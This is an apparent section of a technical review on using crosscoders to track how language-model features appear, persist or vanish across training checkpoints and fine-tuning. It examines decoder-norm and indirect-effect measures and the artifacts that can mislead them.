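Suppose two checkpoints both track whether a subject is plural, but along different directions. Separate autoencoders would learn two features with a low cosine similarity. A crosscoder can instead learn one feature that fires on plural subjects and has a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint, which leaves room in the dictionary for another feature. The feature at a given index then has the same firing pattern at every checkpoint, however far its direction has rotated. This holds only within one crosscoder,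 since another trained from a different seed can learn different features and number them differently.

### The relative decoder norm

If a feature is no use for reconstructing one of the models, the penalty pushes its decoder for that model towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the two decoder lengths to see where a feature belongs:

$$\text{relative decoder norm}_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\,2}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\,1}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\,2}\rVert}$$

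A value near 0 means that the feature belongs to the first model, a value near 1 that it belongs to the second, and 0.5 that it is equally strong in both. If the feature's decoder norm is 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, the value is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, so the feature is stronger in the first model.

A threshold from one study may not apply to another, because studies use different formulas for the score. Some researchers divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.17 for the same feature. Others add up the absolute values of a decoder's coordinates instead of taking its length. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same length, but their sums are 1 and 1.4, so a feature that has only rotated would score 0.58.

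The score also depends on the overall scale of each model's activations. If every activation at the second checkpoint is twice as large, a feature that accounts for the same share of the activations at both checkpoints will have norms of 1 and 2 and score 0.67. Rescaling each model's activations to the same average size before training prevents this.

### Which features matter at which checkpoint

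In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how models learn subject–verb agreement. They chose four checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion parameters, based on jumps in accuracy and in the similarity of middle-layer activations.

| Model | Checkpoints (training tokens) | Agreement tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | English |
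| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | English |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Six languages |

Each crosscoder covered two or three of these checkpoints and had 16,384 features. The researchers trained each one on the output of the model's middle layer over 400 million tokens. Each test consists of the start of a sentence and two possible next tokens, such as "The octopi" followed by "have" or "has". On the English tests, Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near chance at the 128-million-token checkpoint to over 90% at the 4-billion-token checkpoint.

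To find out which features the models used, Bayazit and colleagues defined *m* as the log-probability of the wrong token minus that of the correct one. A feature's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is the change in *m* when its activation is set to zero, so it is positive if the feature supports the correct verb. They estimated it for all features at once with integrated gradients, much as EAP-IG does for edges. The relative indirect effect has the same form as the relative decoder norm:

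$$\text{relative IE}_i = \frac{\lvert \text{IE}_i^{\,2}\rvert}{\lvert \text{IE}_i^{\,1}\rvert + \lvert \text{IE}_i^{\,2}\rvert}$$

If ablating a feature raises *m* by 0.1 at the first checkpoint and 0.9 at the second, its relative indirect effect is 0.9. For three checkpoints, the measure consists of three shares that sum to 1.

The researchers checked both measures by ablating the ten most important features for each English test, one at a time, and comparing the true effects at two checkpoints. In Pythia, the rank correlation with the ratio of true effects was 0.945 for the relative indirect effect and 0.787 for the relative decoder norm. In OLMo, the correlations were 0.952 and 0.843. The relative indirect effect should do well, since it estimates the effect of the same ablation used in the test. Decoder norms alone are a less accurate guide, especially early in training. Between the first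 two Pythia checkpoints, their correlation was 0.71.

### Features that appear, persist or vanish

These are some of the most important features in Pythia-1B, with each checkpoint's share of the indirect effect:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
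| Compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model was about equally accurate after 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Most of the 100 features with the largest effects were shared between these two checkpoints, but many others mattered at only one of them. The features behind a behaviour therefore kept changing after the behaviour had levelled off, as Tigges and colleagues found for attention heads.

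Bayazit and colleagues describe a shift from detectors of particular word pieces to more abstract grammatical features. They labelled the features themselves, without seeing the relative indirect effects. Two of the nine leading features specific to the last Pythia checkpoint don't fit this trend, because they only detect line breaks.

In BLOOM, features that appeared early in training often worked in a single language, such as one that detects the main verb in English, while later ones tended to cover several. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their ten most important features for number agreement at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. Hindi shared few features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones detected punctuation or brackets.

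Replacing Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss more at later checkpoints, by 0.03 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.16 after 4 billion and 0.54 after 286 billion. This is partly because a less trained model already has a high loss, so imperfect reconstructions can raise it less, but the features probably also leave out more of what the final model does.

### Why a feature can be present without mattering

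A decoder norm describes what a feature adds to the activations at one layer. Its effect on the answer also depends on how later layers use that addition. For a small change, the indirect effect at checkpoint *c* is approximately

$$\text{IE}_i^{\,c} \approx -f_i\; d_i^{\,c}\cdot g_c$$

where *g<sub>c</sub>* is the slope of *m* with respect to the activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and a decoder norm of 1 at both checkpoints, so its relative decoder norm is 0.5. At the first checkpoint, later layers ignore its direction, so the product *d*·*g* is zero. At the second, they use the feature to choose the verb, and the product is −0.4. The indirect effects are 0 and 0.8, and the relative indirect effect is 1.

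A crosscoder's decoder norms would not show when a feature starts or stops having an effect. A model can represent whether a subject is plural before its later layers learn to use this to choose the verb form. A feature can also lose its effect while remaining in place, if another feature makes it redundant.

The relative indirect effect hides some differences as well. It uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the other scores 0.5. It also doesn't account for how well each checkpoint does the task. A feature with an effect of 0.5 at both checkpoints scores 0.5 even if that effect is half of a weak early model's preference for the correct verb and an eighth of a confident late model's. Reporting the two signed effects, along with *m* for the intact models, would make these cases easy to tell apart.

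### Thirty-two checkpoints at once

Three checkpoints can show that a feature appeared, but not how quickly. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained each crosscoder on 32 checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the end of training. They trained separate crosscoders for a middle layer of Pythia-160M, with up to 98,304 features, and a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, with 32,768.

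Most features developed in one of two ways. Some, mainly detectors of single tokens, already existed in the untrained model. Their decoder norms dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly declined. The others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and peaked at various later times. Before step 1,000, the model mostly learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur.

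Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present at a checkpoint if its decoder norm there was above 0.3. Most of the features that formed during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This percentage depends on how the checkpoints are spaced, and 20 of the 32 come before step 10,000. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at 66% of the checkpoints, so most of these features must have lasted nearly that long. A feature that forms at step 14,000 and lasts to the end would be present at only 38%, even though it exists for 90% of training. Measuring lifetimes in training steps would avoid this dependence on spacing.

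The direction of a typical feature also turned by almost 90 degrees around step 1,000, then rotated much more slowly. This probably explains why Stecher and colleagues, who used separate autoencoders, found that firing patterns at step 1,000 resembled the final ones while decoder directions did not. A crosscoder can follow a feature through such a turn because it has a decoder for each checkpoint.

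In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for induction and for the broader context mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the link was weak. Across 100 features from Pythia-160M, the correlation between peak time and complexity, as rated by a language model, was 0.31.

To test whether the decoder norm measures a feature's presence at a checkpoint, Ge and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether the feature was firing. The classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm. A large decoder norm is good evidence that the information can be read from the activations, though it doesn't show that the model uses it.

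They also estimated which features help Pythia-160M continue phrases such as "The teachers near the desk" with "are". Features for plural nouns contributed first. Later in training, three other features were each the largest contributor at different checkpoints. One marks compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun, such as "near the desk". The other two mark where such phrases end, one more accurately than the other. Ablating a few tens of features disrupted the behaviour, and keeping only a few tens recovered it.

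### Shared features that look exclusive

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the basic loss can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it. They compared the base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and identified two causes.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and *λ* is 0.6. For a true strength *s*, the decoder norm *n* that minimizes (*s* − *n*)² + *λn* is *s* − *λ*/2, or zero if that is negative. The norms are therefore 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative decoder norm is then 1, although the true strengths would give 0.77. The base model's part of the feature is left in the reconstruction error.

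The second cause, latent decoupling, splits one shared feature into two, each exclusive to one model. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and two decoders of length 1 adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty. Two exclusive features that fire on the same tokens add 1 + 1 = 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

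Their diagnostic, latent scaling, asks how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. For feature *j*, it finds the multiple of the chat decoder that fits them best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{\,\text{chat}} - a_{\text{base}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

It does the same for the chat model and divides the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To separate the two causes, the researchers calculated this ratio once on what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where a high value indicates shrinkage, and once on what it did reconstruct, where a high value indicates decoupling. They accepted a feature as chat-specific if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second was below 0.5.

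The basic crosscoder had 3,176 features that were chat-only by decoder norm, but most of them failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder reduced the problem by enforcing sparsity differently. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of tokens and does not penalize decoder norms. A decoupled pair uses two of these activations where a shared feature would use one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test, including features for false statements by the user and for several reasons to refuse a request.

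Minder and colleagues then tested how much the features contributed to the chat model's predictions. They added selected features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured the gap between its predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. They took 3,176 features from each crosscoder and split them in half by decoder norm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half that looked more chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the other half closed 6%. In the basic crosscoder, the half that looked more chat-specific did no better than the other, but ranking the features by latent scaling identified the ones that closed more of the gap.

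Studies of pretraining can have the same problems. Bayazit and colleagues used the basic penalty, and the relative indirect effect doesn't correct for it, because if shrinkage sets a feature's decoder to zero at one checkpoint, ablating the feature there changes nothing and its indirect effect is also zero. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong activations, which should reduce shrinkage, but they still computed it separately for each checkpoint and summed the results. One shared feature therefore incurs the same penalty as two exclusive ones, and only the limited size of the dictionary discourages splitting a shared feature in two.

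Ge and colleagues report that splitting was rare and affected very active features. In a study of training, a split would look like one feature disappearing as another emerges. Two of the three features that replaced one another in the agreement task mark the end of a phrase, so part of that turnover could be a split. Applying latent scaling between checkpoints would test this.

### Different features that look shared

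The shared activation can cause the opposite error. Suppose a late checkpoint has a feature for plural subjects, while an early one has only a feature for words ending in "-s". If the early feature is active on 80% of the tokens where the late one fires, the crosscoder can use one feature for both, with decoder norms of about 0.8 and 1. The relative decoder norm is 0.56, so the feature counts as shared, although the early model responds to spelling and the late one to grammar. This difference isn't visible in the shared activation, which is the same for both models by construction.

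Running each model's encoder separately gives only a rough idea of what each model responds to, because the crosscoder learned its bias for the sum of the encoders' outputs. If each model contributes 1 and the bias is −1.5, the joint activation is 0.5, but either model alone gives −0.5, which the activation function sets to zero, so the feature would seem absent from both. Training a separate classifier on each model's activations, with its own threshold, would be a fairer test.

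BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over a feature that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model, even if the exclusive feature is an important result of fine-tuning. Choosing the strongest features separately for each model removed this bias and produced more chat-only features, but it also increased decoupling, and the number of genuinely chat-specific features did not increase.

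Some crosscoders also reserve part of the dictionary for shared features. This stops the crosscoder from representing common structure with pairs of exclusive features, but the features in the reserved part look shared because the design requires it. Researchers counting shared features should exclude them, or at least report them separately.

### Alignment training and reinforcement learning

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used such a block in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* to compare six methods of training models on human preferences. They applied each method to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, then trained crosscoders on each pair of original and resulting models. Each model had its own encoder, and the crosscoder kept the 400 strongest features and forced 6% of the dictionary to be shared. They classified features by their relative decoder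 norm and by the angle between each feature's two decoder vectors, which distinguishes features that only became stronger or weaker from those that changed direction.

They concluded that the methods change models differently. In two of the three models, DPO and ORPO made it harder for a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, which the researchers link to shared features that rotated under DPO and weakened under ORPO. KTO and GRPO made the answers easier to tell apart, while PPO and SimPO mostly left the features unchanged. But the pattern varied with the model, and the ORPO result may reflect general damage, since ORPO lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12.

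The forced block, the joint limit of 400 features, and the extra loss term for reconstructing one model from the other's features all favour shared features. Sinha and colleagues set the boundary between shared and exclusive features by fitting a statistical model to the observed norms. If they fitted it separately for each crosscoder, a feature with the same relative norm could count as shared under one training method and exclusive under another.

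In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used the basic penalty, which errs in the other direction. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 maths problems, either by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Reinforcement learning helped more outside maths. On a common-sense test, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 20.1% to 50.5%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it slightly to 19.6%.

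In crosscoders comparing each trained model with the original, most features had a relative decoder norm near 0.5. Fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern. Shi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning largely preserves the original features. But the learning rate for fine-tuning was 50 times higher than for reinforcement learning, so the contrast may partly reflect how much the weights changed. Latent scaling would be useful, since decoupling could have added to the number of exclusive features.

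They compared checkpoints without a joint crosscoder. They saved five checkpoints from each run, trained a separate crosscoder between each checkpoint and the original model, and compared the 50 most exclusive features by index. Overlap between checkpoints was high for fine-tuning, but for reinforcement learning there was almost none even between neighbouring checkpoints. However, they warn that the same index in two separately trained crosscoders may not refer to the same feature.

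The high overlap after fine-tuning suggests that the crosscoders started from the same weights, so some indices probably did correspond. But reinforcement learning left few features with extreme norms, so the top 50 would include many with nearly equal scores, and small differences between crosscoders could reorder them. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the features kept changing. Training one crosscoder on the original model and all five checkpoints would have given each feature the same index throughout.

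Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind the broader improvement. They took questions that the original model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right, and kept the features whose activation rose on all five non-maths tests. This left 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero in the trained models lowered scores on those questions by 14 to 46 percentage points. Increasing them in the original models raised scores by 12.5 to 56 points.

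The choice of questions exaggerates both effects. The trained model starts at 100% on them, so disruption can only lower its score, and the original model starts at 0%, so changing its answers can only raise its score. On a question with four options, switching at random from a wrong answer to another option would be right a third of the time, which is close to many of the reported gains. Intervening on the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the identified features.

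### Different sizes and different connections

In principle, a crosscoder could work with models of different widths, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. It could take 768 numbers per token from Pythia-160M and 4,096 from Pythia-6.9B, provided that both models tokenize text in the same way. After rescaling the activations, a researcher could still compute the relative decoder norm, but not the angle between the two decoders, since they lie in different spaces. The researcher would also have to choose which layers to pair.

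The evidence so far comes from models of equal size. Ge and colleagues studied two sizes but trained a separate crosscoder for each, so their results show that features develop on a similar schedule in both models but do not match individual features between them. The dictionaries also differed in capacity, with 128 features per activation dimension for the small model and 8 for the large one. The memory and computation required are another obstacle, because they grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

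A crosscoder trained jointly on two models of different sizes would need a control for its bias toward shared features. If the dictionary is too small for everything the larger model represents, training will tend to favor features that help reconstruct both models over those that help reconstruct only one. Measuring how well the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations, and retraining it with a larger dictionary, would show whether features exclusive to one model had been left out.

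Even a perfect set of shared features would match only the nodes of two circuits. These studies trained each crosscoder on one layer, or on the average of three neighbouring layers in Sinha and colleagues' case, so they don't show how features in one layer affect those in the next. Bayazit and colleagues leave circuits to future work.

Crosscoders make that comparison easier to set up. With one crosscoder at an earlier layer and another at a later layer, a researcher can calculate the connection strengths *W* = *EJD* for each checkpoint, as Li did with separately trained autoencoders. Because features have the same numbering in both checkpoints, they can compare the strengths entry by entry, without first translating one checkpoint's features into the other's. For example, a feature for plural subjects and one that predicts a plural verb might both have relative decoder norms of 0.5, while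 the connection between them grows from 0.1 to 0.8. Training a second pair of crosscoders from another seed would show how much of such a change comes from the crosscoders themselves.
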